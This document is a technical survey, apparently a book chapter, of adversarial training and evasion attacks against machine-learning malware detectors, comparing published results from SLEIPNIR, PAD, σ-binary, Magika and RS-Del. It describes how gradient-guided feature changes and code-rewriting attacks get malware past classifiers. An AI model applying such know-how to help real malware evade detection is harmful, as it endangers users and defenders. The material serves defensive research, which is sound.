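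Wong and colleagues showed that a fairly robust network could suddenly lose all its accuracy under PGD, within a couple of passes through the data, while its results under FGSM kept improving. They called this catastrophic overfitting and found that starting FGSM from a random point could prevent it. The table gives results for the same budget of 8/255, tested against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

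| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

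Wong and colleagues describe FGSM with a random start as equal to PGD for training. Their comparison with the results published by Mądry and colleagues supports this, but in their own runs PGD was 4.6 percentage points ahead and took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM.

The one-feature classifier from earlier shows what an overfitted network may look like. FGSM jumped over the evading range and landed where the classifier still detects the sample. A developer who trained on such examples would see a low loss and might conclude that the model was robust. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on an overfitted network, PGD also tended to find changes smaller than the full budget. They suggested that the network had learned to resist only the changes FGSM makes, which move a feature by the full budget or not at all.

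*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the changes smaller. If FGSM starts at a random point and takes a step equal to the budget, about half the features reach the limit and the rest stop short. The average change is then three quarters of the budget, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. A step of 16/255 always reaches the limit, which fits the collapse in the table.

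According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), a random start helps mainly by letting the network recover once it has begun to overfit. The researchers tested this by training a network using FGSM without random starts and switching to PGD for a few minibatches whenever it collapsed. That network overfitted and recovered several times but ended up robust, whereas one trained using only FGSM with a random start collapsed after about 15,000 minibatches.

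Later work also found that a random start does not fully prevent collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that, with a budget of 16/255, FGSM training with a random start gave 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found that FGSM training with a small step of 4/255 did not collapse, and that choosing the starting point separately for each sample prevented collapse even with large steps.

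Wong and colleagues recommend running five steps of PGD on one training minibatch at the end of each pass through the data, and stopping training if accuracy under that attack has suddenly dropped. This check takes little computation and works whatever caused the drop.

All these experiments used photographs. Binary features have no values between 0 and 1, so the explanation based on intermediate changes does not carry over directly. But a malware classifier can still fail on combinations of features that its training attack never produces. A milder form of this problem appeared in the network that Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained with deterministic rounding, which had a much higher evasion rate under randomised rounding.

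### The settings a developer chooses

The budget limits how many features the training attack may change. SLEIPNIR puts no limit on the number of added features. Bostani and colleagues tested limits from 5 to 100 changed features, in increments of 5, on Android classifiers. A larger budget exposes the model to more of the changes an attacker might make, but also trains it to label more unusual feature vectors as malware.

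The number and size of the steps determine how thoroughly the attack searches within the budget. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, and seven steps of 2 for colour photographs with a budget of 8. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the attack can reach the limit and still change direction. They did not use restarts during training, because each sample gets a new random start the next time it is used.

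The share of adversarial samples is the proportion of training malware that the developer attacks. SLEIPNIR uses 100%, while Bostani and colleagues varied the share from 10% to 100%. As the share rose, neural networks often became more robust and lost little clean performance. A linear model also became more robust, but its clean performance dropped markedly. Bostani and colleagues suggest that a linear model is too inflexible to fit new adversarial examples without losing what it learned from earlier ones.

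Model size matters for neural networks too. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size. A malware classifier could fail the same way by flagging every file.

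## How much detection comes back, and against which attacks

Adversarial training usually restores most of the detection lost to the attack used in training. Against other attacks, it restores anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the lost detection. A study that tests only the training attack is therefore likely to report a large recovery, even if the classifier still fails against every other attack.

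### SLEIPNIR's results

In 2018, Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained six networks of the same design and tested each against every attack in the study. They used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign Windows files with 22,761 yes-or-no API features, and kept 3,800 files of each class for testing. One network had ordinary training, four were trained using SLEIPNIR with a different attack each, and the sixth was trained using the attack of Grosse and colleagues, which adds one absent feature at a time.

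The table gives evasion rates under 50-step attacks. Bold marks the cells where the training and test attacks are the same.

| Training attack | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| dFGSM | 6.4% | **6.4%** | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| rFGSM | 5.7% | 7.0% | **5.9%** | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
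| BGA | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | **7.6%** | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| BCA | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | **7.9%** | 98.6% |
| Grosse and colleagues | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | **15.6%** |

Without a defence, every attack except BCA raised the evasion rate from 8.1% to 99.7%. Training with randomised rounding (rFGSM) cut the evasion rate under the rFGSM attack to 5.9%. The same network misses 5.7% of malware without an attack, so the attack got only about eight more of the 3,800 files past it. Grosse and colleagues' attack still reached an evasion rate of 35.0%, or 1,330 files. Its success rate was about 31%, counting only malware that the network normally detects.

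The network trained with BCA did just as well against BCA, which evaded it 7.9% of the time. But both versions of FGSM evaded it 99.5% of the time, almost as often as they evaded the undefended network.

### Reading the diagonal

Each of the four SLEIPNIR networks misses at most 0.3 percentage points more malware under the attack used to train it than it does without an attack. This is the intended result of the min-max objective. Each update lowers the loss on the malware versions that the training attack finds, so by the end of training the attack finds hardly any that evade detection. Training does not directly lower the loss on versions that the attack never reaches.

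The last row is a slight exception to the pattern, because BCA was less effective against that network than the attack used to train the network. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this to the attack of Grosse and colleagues, which raises the benign output instead of the loss and so does not exactly fit the min-max objective. But BCA and the Grosse attack should rank the features in the same order, so a simpler explanation is that BCA, as they ran it, was a weak attack. It was also by far the least effective against the undefended network. Most of the 15.6% in the last row comes from the 14.0% of malware that the network misses without any attack.

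Training on a given attack was not always the best defence against it. The network trained on rFGSM had lower evasion rates under BGA and BCA than the networks trained on those attacks. This may be partly because it flagged more files in general, since it also produced more false positives than the other networks.

### What the training attack leaves out

The weaknesses in the table may reflect how far each attack moves from the original file. In 50 steps of 0.02, dFGSM can add every absent feature whose gradient stays positive, which could mean thousands, while BCA can add at most 50. The network trained on dFGSM held up well against BGA, which also adds many features at once, but much less well against the two attacks that add them one at a time. The network trained on BCA had the opposite weakness, failing against attacks that add many features at once.

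Al-Dujaili and colleagues offer a related explanation based on the number of distinct malware vectors each network receives during training. The next table lists that number, relative to ordinary training, alongside the average and highest evasion rates across the five attacks.

| Training attack | Distinct malware vectors | Average evasion rate | Highest evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 88.1% | 99.7% |
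| BCA | 1.0 | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Grosse and colleagues | 1.6 | 41.2% | 69.3% |
| dFGSM | 2.6 | 32.3% | 99.2% |
| BGA | 3.5 | 28.9% | 68.4% |
| rFGSM | 4.0 | 12.1% | 35.0% |

The average evasion rate falls steadily as the number of distinct vectors rises. Six networks are too few to establish a rule, but the BCA row fits the explanation well. In 150 passes through the data, BCA produced only about one distinct vector per malware file, so the network had little more variety to learn from than in ordinary training. Training on those vectors was still enough to stop BCA itself, presumably because BCA kept making much the same additions.

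For security, the highest evasion rate matters more than the average. An attacker can try all five attacks on a file and keep whichever one works, so their evasion rate is at least the highest in the row. By this measure the dFGSM network is nearly undefended, although its average is the third best. The rFGSM network's 35.0% is only a lower limit, since the five attacks do not include later ones such as σ-binary.

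### The same training on smaller data

Podschwadt and Takabi also trained a network with dFGSM, and it resisted other attacks better than the Windows network did. Their defence comparison appears to use the small APDS dataset of Android permissions, since the evasion rates for the undefended network match those for APDS. The table shows the evasion rates for the undefended and hardened networks in each study.

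| Test attack | Windows API calls (Al-Dujaili and colleagues) | Android permissions (Podschwadt and Takabi) |
|---|---|---|
| dFGSM (used in training) | 99.7% → 6.4% | 100% → 7.8% |
| rFGSM | 99.7% → 21.1% | 100% → 7.8% |
| BGA | 99.7% → 7.3% | 11.7% → 3.9% |
| BCA | 41.7% → 27.4% | 13.7% → 3.9% |
| Grosse and colleagues | 99.7% → 99.2% | 100% → 27.5% |
| MalGAN | – | 77.1% → 62.5% |
| Removing features | – | 100% → 100% |
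| Alternately removing and adding | – | 100% → 25.5% |

The two studies report similar results against the attack used in training but very different results against the attack of Grosse and colleagues. With 330 features instead of 22,761, there are far fewer combinations that training could miss. Podschwadt and Takabi also limited that attack to at most 25 changes when they introduced it. Their test set had only about 50 malicious apps, so each app accounts for about two percentage points. The difference between 99.2% and 27.5% is much too large to be due to chance, but a four-point gap between two attacks on the Android network could be.

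MalGAN trains a neural network to generate the features it adds to an app. On the undefended APDS network, it changed about 164 of the 330 features per app, far more than the other attacks needed. Adversarial training with dFGSM gave little protection against MalGAN, even though both attacks only add features.

The attack that removes features succeeded on every app, because adversarial training used an attack that could only add them. After one training step on (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, the four-feature classifier detected all four versions that an attacker could make by adding features. But if the attacker removes the malware's two original features instead, the score equals the bias, −0.269, and the classifier labels the sample benign.

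Podschwadt and Takabi do not count this result against the defence, because they assume their main attacker cannot make removals. But a developer who expects attackers to rewrite parts of their malware should count it. The lower rate for the alternating attack is not reassuring, because it again reflects a poor search.

### How other defences compared

Adversarial training was the only one of the four defences in Podschwadt and Takabi's comparison that gave substantial protection without ruining detection of unaltered malware. The others were:

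- **Distillation**, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities. dFGSM still evaded it every time, and the evasion rate under BGA rose from 11.7% to 100%.
- **Random feature nullification**, which switches off random features during training and use. It cut the evasion rate under dFGSM to 13.7%, but the network missed 85.6% of malware that nobody had altered.
- **An ensemble of three networks**, which dFGSM also evaded every time. It did, however, reduce the evasion rate under MalGAN from 77.1% to 12.5%, better than adversarial training.

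Huang and colleagues compared four defences for the McAfee detector and also found that training on adversarial examples worked best overall. They made the examples by running JSMA against a substitute network. Retraining raised detection of such examples from 30.4% to 93.1%, while detection of unaltered malware stayed at about 88%. Reducing the input to 19 principal components, combinations of features that capture most of the variation in the data, detected nearly as many adversarial examples (91.3%) but produced many more false alarms. Distillation detected 57.7%, and feature squeezing, which simplifies each input and checks whether the prediction changes, detected 55.4%.

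The 93.1% is a narrower measure than the SLEIPNIR figures because Huang and colleagues made the training and test examples with the same attack on the same substitute network. Retraining therefore taught the detector to recognise more examples made the same way, and the test did not show whether a new attack on the retrained detector would succeed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that defending against a powerful attacker who adapts to the defence remains an open challenge.

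Retraining on more adversarial examples does not always help. Podschwadt and Takabi note that Grosse and colleagues found their network more vulnerable after adding more than 100 examples.

### Five attacks on image-based detectors

Training on several attacks at once might close the gaps between them. Khormali, Abusnaina and colleagues (2019) tried this in *COPYCAT* for networks that read files as greyscale images. For this adversarial retraining, they ran five attacks against the original network to produce five altered versions of each file, added them all to the training data and trained a new network.

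The table gives the share of files that the networks misclassified under attack. The second dataset contains malware for internet-connected (IoT) devices. Two of the attacks have not been described yet. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier's boundary as a straight line and steps towards it to find a small change that flips the label. The momentum iterative method (MIM) resembles PGD, but each step also carries over some of the direction of earlier steps.

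| Attack | Windows, before | Windows, after | IoT, before | IoT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.08% | 8.68% | 93.19% | 0.80% |
| PGD | 99.63% | 27.80% | 100% | 5.47% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.45% | 26.12% | 100% | 15.76% |
| MIM | 99.54% | 77.76% | 100% | 4.98% |
| DeepFool | 99.45% | 83.24% | 100% | 97.43% |

Retraining nearly eliminated misclassification under FGSM on the IoT data and greatly reduced it on the Windows data. It helped less against PGD, even though the training data included PGD examples, and hardly at all against DeepFool. MIM and PGD had the same perturbation budget and number of steps, yet on the Windows data the retrained network misclassified almost three times as many files under MIM. Training on an attack's examples therefore does not guarantee resistance to that attack when the examples come from an older model.

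DeepFool has no fixed budget, so it can keep enlarging a change until the label flips. This may explain part of its success, but not all of it, because the Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for a small change without a fixed budget and lost most of its effect. Measuring how much larger DeepFool's changes had to be after retraining would be more informative.

The low figures are also hard to interpret because about 91% of the Windows files were malware, and the rates count errors in both directions, including benign files that the attack made look malicious. If the test set had the same mix, a classifier that called every file malicious would be wrong 8.6% of the time, almost the same as the 8.68% rate for FGSM after retraining. DeepFool fooled the retrained network too often for it to have been doing this, but the 8.68% figure alone can't rule it out.

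None of the adversarial examples in this table ran as programs. On the Windows data, the attacks changed between 71% and 89% of each image's pixels on average, which overwrote the code. Khormali and colleagues also devised an attack that produces working files by appending a benign program to the malware. When that program was 4.4 MB, the classifier labelled 73.5% of the Windows malware benign. Their before-and-after figures for retraining cover the five image attacks but not this one, so they don't show how far retraining restores detection of malware that still runs.

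### Attacks that rewrite code

Researchers have used working files to test classifiers that read raw bytes. Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2019) introduced two attacks that alter a program's code without changing what it does. In-place replacement (IPR) replaces instructions with equivalent ones. Displacement (Disp) moves blocks of instructions elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.

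Both attacks use the gradient to decide which changes to keep. If Δ is the resulting change to the file's embedding and **g** is the gradient of the loss, they keep a change only when:

Δ · **g** > 0

Such a change raises the loss under a linear approximation. In the 2019 tests, this approach's success rate was often nearly 100% against three undefended networks and, in some cases, 85% against commercial antivirus products.

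In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues then trained networks against these attacks and the appended-byte attack of Kreuk and colleagues. They had 278,316 Windows files, and the attacks could transform 126,009 of them. The test attacks were white-box and changed the files themselves. The table gives each attack's success rate before and after training on that type of attack.

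| Attack | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disp | 90% | 5% | 94% |
| IPR | 26% | 6% | 77% |
| Kreuk and colleagues | 84% | 30% | 64% |

The drop from 90% to 5% is the best case. The result for appended bytes is weaker, possibly because the attacker can give them any value, while replaced instructions must be equivalent to the originals. That restriction may also explain why IPR succeeded only 26% of the time before training.

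*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier evaluation, which transformed 100 malicious files with each attack and repeated the process five times. The threshold for a successful attack corresponded to a false positive rate of 0.1%, which makes the figures for different networks easier to compare than SLEIPNIR's. But the sample is small, so if five of the 100 files evade detection, the evasion rate for similar malware could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

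The attacks also work only on 32-bit programs that a disassembler can translate into instructions. They cannot handle packed files, whose code stays compressed or encrypted until they run. The files chosen for attack were ones that MalConv already classified correctly with high confidence.

Another defence did much worse against Disp. When Lucas and colleagues hid a random quarter of each program's code bytes from the classifier, the attack's success rate fell only from 86% to 65%. Detection of unaltered malware at a 0.1% false positive rate dropped from 96% to 56%.

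### What carried over between byte attacks

Lucas and colleagues trained networks on malware to which they had applied the same kinds of transformation as IPR and Disp, but at random instead of guided by the gradient. These networks gained no useful protection against the real attacks. Random additions to yes-or-no features had been similarly ineffective as an attack.

Weaker versions of the real attacks were much more useful. Lucas and colleagues put less effort into generating each training example, for instance by running fewer iterations, and then tested the networks against the full attacks. In most cases the networks still became more robust. This was not guaranteed, because FGSM training can cause catastrophic overfitting on photographs. The weakened byte attacks still made the same kinds of changes as the full versions, so training covered the right part of the perturbation set, though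 less thoroughly.

Adversarial training also gave some protection against attacks not used in training, cutting their success by up to 65%. For example, training on the appended-byte attack of Kreuk and colleagues gave some resistance to Disp, possibly because both attacks insert bytes that do not affect what the program does.

Lucas and colleagues also trained one network on three kinds of attack, and it came close to the best result against each. Khormali and colleagues had much less success with five. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Lucas and colleagues kept generating examples against the current version of the network, while Khormali and colleagues generated theirs once, against the original.

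A training method called Greedy changes the most influential bytes without keeping the program intact. It gave some robustness against all the attacks, though less than training on real attacks did. The 2024 follow-up improved it and reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from a worst case of 100% to less than 20%.

### Correct labels and misleading scores

Retraining can also help decision-tree classifiers, which have no usable gradient. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested this on gradient-boosted trees with EMBER features, using adversarial files from five generators that mostly search by trial and error. The study used two collections, one sorted by malware family and the other by type, such as trojan or spyware. Before retraining, 26.1% of the adversarial test files in the family collection and 72.9% in the type collection passed as benign.

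The researchers then replaced between 0.1% and 20% of the training data with other adversarial files from the same generators. When all of these files were labeled correctly, the evasion rate fell in both collections, apart from minor fluctuations. In the type collection, the rate fell further as the share of adversarial files grew.

Wrong labels instead raised the evasion rate in the family collection from 26.1% to 92.8% when adversarial files labelled benign made up just 0.5% of the training data. Retraining still helped in that collection when 10% of the added files had the wrong label, but did harm at 20%. In the type collection, it still helped at 20%.

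Such errors could easily occur in practice. Developers often label new files with the verdicts of existing antivirus products, and a file made to evade one product may evade others too. It would then enter the training data labeled as benign, and the new classifier would learn to let similar files through.

The usual quality score gave almost no warning of this. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malware detected:

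F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The family classifier's F1 stayed at 0.9960 after the researchers added the mislabelled files, even though it now missed most adversarial malware. Even when mislabelled files made up 20% of the training data, F1 fell only to 0.9913. F1 stayed high because the test set contained only ordinary files, which the classifier still handled well.

Correct labels have only been shown to help in a favourable case, where the training and test files came from the same generators and nobody attacked the retrained classifiers directly. The researchers also did not check that the altered files still worked. The family classifier was also unusually narrow, detecting 99.2% of the malware in its own test set but only 27.5% in the type collection. Its low starting evasion rate of 26.1% may therefore be due more to the similarity of the files than to robustness.

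## Stronger attacks, larger budgets and the lack of a guarantee

A developer who has trained a classifier against PGD might argue that it is secure against every evasion attack, including those nobody has invented yet. The argument needs three premises:

1. PGD finds a version of each file that is nearly as damaging as the worst one in the perturbation set.
2. The perturbation set contains every change a real attacker would make.
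3. Robustness on the training files carries over to new files.

If all three premises hold and the training loss is low, hardly any malware can evade the classifier. Mądry and colleagues gave evidence for the first premise using photographs, but that premise has failed in tests on malware.

### Does PGD find the worst case?

In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) hardened several neural networks on Malscan, a collection of about 23,000 Android apps described by 10,000 yes-or-no features. One network, AT-rFGSM, follows SLEIPNIR's approach but trains against PGD-ℓ∞, so the training attack can remove features as well as add them. Another, AT-MaxMA, trains against a mixture of attacks that runs PGD-ℓ1, PGD-ℓ2 and PGD-ℓ∞ on each sample and keeps the result with the highest loss.

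The table shows the share of malware each network still detected. The attacks had no limit on how many features they could change. Mimicry, which uses no gradients, makes the malware's features resemble those of a benign app. In these tests, it tried 30 benign apps for each sample.

| Test attack | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.16% | 99.61% |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 99.16% | 99.52% |
| PGD-ℓ2 | 63.94% | 81.55% |
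| PGD-ℓ1 | 6.00% | 71.68% |
| Mixture, run once | 5.74% | 61.77% |
| Mixture, run five times in a row | 1.65% | 47.07% |
| Mimicry, 30 benign apps | 39.94% | 52.48% |

PGD-ℓ∞ had no effect on AT-rFGSM's detection rate, while PGD-ℓ1 got 94% of the malware past the same network. Both attacks search the same perturbation set, so evading versions existed for at least 93% of the samples on which PGD-ℓ∞ failed. PGD-ℓ∞ probably failed because it changes every feature at once, and the network had learned to recognise such heavy changes during training. PGD-ℓ1 changes one feature at a time and stops as soon as the sample evades detection.

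Training against the mixture helped a great deal, but it did not make the search for evasions reliable. When Li and colleagues ran the mixture five times, starting each run where the last one ended, AT-MaxMA's detection rate fell by another 15 percentage points, so a single run had missed many evasions.

### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because the model's gradients no longer point towards evading samples that still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

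Multiplying the weights and bias of the four-feature classifier by 100 leaves every verdict unchanged, because every score keeps its sign. But the malware sample (1, 1, 0, 0) now scores 250 instead of 2.5, and its malware probability differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that difference, so the single-precision arithmetic common in neural network software rounds the gradient to exactly 0. FGSM and PGD then leave the sample unchanged. The version with all four features still evades detection, with a score of −100. An attacker could find it by using the gradient of the score instead of the loss.

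Evaluators can expose false results like this by adding steps and restarts until the detection rate stops falling, as the repeated mixture did for AT-MaxMA. They can also run an attack that uses no gradients, which should do worse than a white-box gradient attack because it uses less information. Mimicry did much better than PGD-ℓ∞ against both networks, so PGD-ℓ∞ had missed evasions, whether because of masking or a poor search.

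Another check is to remove the budget. If the attacker may add and remove any feature, every malware sample can be given the exact feature vector of a benign app, so a working attack should nearly always succeed. Most malware studies forbid some changes, so the success rate may level off below 100%, but it should never fall as the budget grows.

### How PAD tries to make the search reliable

Li and colleagues designed PAD (principled adversarial malware detection) to address the weakness in the first premise. It combines a malware detector with an adversary detector, which scores how unusual a feature vector is. They set the adversary detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the apps in a validation set. If the adversary detector does not flag an app, PAD uses the malware detector's label. If it flags an app that the malware detector labels benign, PAD returns "not sure", and a cautious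 operator can treat the app as malware.

An attacker has to get past both detectors, so the training attack maximises a combined objective:

J(x̄) = L(θ, x̄, malware) − λ · g(x̄)

Here *g* is the adversary detector's score, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding that detector. Li and colleagues built *g* as an input convex neural network, which makes the score bowl-shaped. If the bowl is strongly curved, subtracting a large enough multiple of it from a smooth loss leaves a dome with a single peak, so gradient steps can't get stuck on a lower one. Li and colleagues replaced ReLUs with a smooth alternative because ReLUs would put sharp bends in the loss.

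The full defence, PAD-SMA, trains both detectors against a "stepwise mixture of attacks". At each step, this attack computes PGD-ℓ1, PGD-ℓ2 and PGD-ℓ∞ moves and keeps the one that gives the highest objective after rounding.

Li and colleagues prove that the search approaches the peak. After *T* steps on *d* features, the share of the original gap that remains is at most:

exp(−c · T / d)

The constant *c* depends on the curvature of the two detectors and cannot exceed 1. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, the bound is at least exp(−0.01), or 99%. The theorem therefore guarantees only slight progress, though the search may do far better in practice.

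The proof also requires λ to be large enough to produce a dome, but an attacker can choose a smaller value. Li and colleagues argue that training makes small values less useful to the attacker. However, when they measured the curvature around 100 Malscan samples, some directions still curved upwards. They describe PAD as a provable defence, but their proof concerns the convergence of the attack and the training and sets no limit on the share of malware that can evade the detectors.

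PAD-SMA nevertheless performed much better in tests than earlier defences. Its accuracy on Malscan malware stayed at or above 83.45% under 15 gradient-based attacks that targeted both detectors, while AT-MaxMA's lowest accuracy under gradient attacks was 47.07%. Mimicry with 30 benign apps reduced PAD-SMA's accuracy to 53.68%, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. This attack uses no gradients but found nearly three times as many evasions as the best gradient-based attack, so the other 15 results may overstate PAD-SMA's robustness.

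### How σ-binary overturned the result

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested the same kinds of defence on Malscan with σ-binary, their attack for yes-or-no features. Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, it looks for the smallest change that evades detection. The number of changed features has no useful gradient, so σ-binary replaces it with a smooth approximation:

Σ δⱼ² / (δⱼ² + σ)

With σ at 0.01, a change of 0.5 to one feature counts as 0.96 of a feature, while a change of 0.01 counts as 0.01 of a feature. Minimising the sum of these values favours a few large changes over many small ones.

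At each step, σ-binary moves along the gradient of a loss that combines this count with the scores of both detectors. It then resets very small changes to zero, applies prioritised rounding, and keeps the smallest whole-valued change that has evaded detection so far. Rounding can make a solution that lies exactly on the boundary fail, so once the search settles, the attack also varies its target distance past the boundary.

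The table shows the share of malware that evaded each defence when the attacker could change at most 10 features, at most 50, or any number. The last column gives the median number of changes in successful attacks.

| Defence | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 |
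| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 |

Adversarial training made evasion harder but rarely impossible. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also tested four defences that added an adversary detector without hardening the malware detector. Evading each of them took a median of four changes, the same as for the undefended network.

An attack is adaptive if its designer takes the defence into account. The figures for PAD-SMA come from an adaptive version of σ-binary, built to evade both the malware detector and the adversary detector. Its success rate was 94.56%, compared with 3.32% for a non-adaptive version that targeted only the malware detector. The non-adaptive version usually fooled the malware detector, but the adversary detector then flagged the result. A developer who tested only the non-adaptive version would have concluded that PAD-SMA was almost impossible to evade.

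σ-binary itself may explain little of the difference from Li and colleagues' results. In their tests, PGD-ℓ2 evaded PAD-SMA about 4% of the time (95.90% accuracy). Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's version succeeded 79.90% of the time. They ran 10,000 steps instead of 200, tuned the settings for each defence and used prioritised rounding. They also trained their own copies of the models, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

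The ranking of attacks also changed. In Li and colleagues' tests of AT-MaxMA, PGD-ℓ1 was far stronger than PGD-ℓ∞, but in the later tests PGD-ℓ1 succeeded 32.76% of the time and PGD-ℓ∞ 84.09%. A developer therefore cannot choose one of these attacks in advance and assume it will approximate the worst case.

### Is an unlimited budget a fair test?

The 94.56% matters only if the second premise holds, that the perturbation set matches what a real attacker would do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* argues that malware authors have no inherent reason to keep their changes small, because a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does harm. Li and colleagues trained PAD-SMA without limiting the number of changes, so an unlimited attack tests their defence under the conditions it was trained for.

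However, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked feature vectors and did not test working apps. A large set of changes is more likely to include combinations that no working app can have, or to need code with side effects that make the app detectable again. The success rates for attacks with unlimited changes may therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve with real files.

Removing the limit on changes also hides most of the difference between the defences. Success rates across the defences lie within five percentage points of each other without a limit, but range from 23% to 51% with ten changes. If each change takes the attacker about the same effort, evading AT-MaxMA takes several times as much effort as evading an undefended network. That assumption is doubtful, since Pierazzi and colleagues found that an attack could alter more features without making larger changes to the app.

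The unlimited test is a fair way to check a claim that a model resists any allowed change. The results at 10 and 50 changes are more useful for judging how much harder a defence makes the attacker's work, although a better search could raise them. They also make the hardened models look slightly better than they are, because each test used the model's own threshold. AT-MaxMA wrongly flagged 9.61% of benign apps, compared with 3.13% for the undefended network, and a network that flags more files in general is harder to evade.

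### Magika and the limits of a byte budget

The study of Magika, a Google model in Gmail's malware detection pipeline, shows the consequences of a small training budget. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of a file (the first, middle and last 512) and identifies its type, such as PDF or ZIP, but does not decide whether the file is malicious. Gmail used that result, along with other checks, to send each attachment to a suitable malware scanner, so a mistake could send a malicious PDF to a scanner designed for Windows programs.

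Google had published the Magika model with the same parameters that Gmail used at the time. In a white-box attack on files in seven common formats, changing 13 bytes preserved the files' format but was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them.

The researchers then tested whether a private model would be safer. With ten changed bytes, adversarial examples made on one substitute model fooled it 35% of the time. When the attacker trained many substitutes and searched for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate approached that of a direct attack.

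The researchers adversarially trained the private model on examples with up to 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes. This helped against changes of about five bytes, but attacks built on the substitute with larger changes still fooled the private model. When the attacker changed more bytes than the training examples had, the success rate rose to nearly 100%. The attacker could also adversarially train the substitutes, which would make them imitate the hardened model better. The researchers did not pursue the defence further, partly because it made the model less accurate on ordinary files.

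Their training procedure may have made the defence look weaker than it could be, because they generated all the adversarial examples against the public model instead of against the private model as it changed. Under Bostani and colleagues' distinction, this is closer to adversarial retraining than to adversarial training. The experiment does not show how well adversarial training against the private model would have worked, though that would still have needed a byte budget.

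Gmail adopted a different defence, which scrambles the input with a secret key before passing it to the model. Even an attacker able to train hundreds of substitute models needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Someone who obtained the key and the model's parameters could still mount a white-box attack.

### Does robustness carry over to new files?

The third premise has held up better, at least when the new files resemble the training data. SLEIPNIR's network trained with randomised rounding almost completely resisted the attack it was trained against, on test files outside its training set. AT-rFGSM's 99.16% under the attack it was trained against was also measured on apps outside its training set.

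In both studies, however, the training and test files came from the same collection. Li and colleagues randomly split the Malscan apps, which date from 2011 to 2018, so the network could train on apps from every period in the test set. A random split doesn't show how the network would handle malware written after its training data was collected.

### Proving that a small change cannot matter

A failed attack does not prove that a better one would fail too. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, note that months before a 2018 machine learning conference took place, researchers had already broken the defences in six of the nine defence papers it had accepted, and that they broke another thirteen defences soon afterwards. This history led some researchers to certified robustness, a proof that no change within a stated perturbation set can alter the classifier's decision.

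RS-Del provides such a proof for byte sequences. It uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote. RS-Del makes the copies by deleting each byte with a fixed probability *p*. A version of MalConv trained on files shortened this way then classifies each copy.

Suppose *p* is 99.5% and an attacker replaces 128 bytes of a malicious file. The chance that the random deletion removes all 128 is 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%. When it does, MalConv receives an input that was equally likely to come from the original file. If every copy of the original gets a malware vote, at least that share of the altered file's copies will too, so the verdict can't change.

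In general, let μ (mu) be the share of malware votes for the original file. After *r* insertions, deletions or replacements, the share is at least:

μ − 1 + pʳ

With a majority vote, the classifier is certifiably robust as long as this bound stays above one half. With *p* at 99.5%, a file with a unanimous vote is certified against edits of up to 138 bytes, and a file with 75% of the votes against edits of up to 57. RS-Del estimates the vote share μ from roughly a thousand sampled copies, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty.

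The next table shows the trade-off on one of the two Windows datasets that Huang and colleagues used. The last column gives the median number of changed bytes that the certificate covers.

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Certified change |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
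| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

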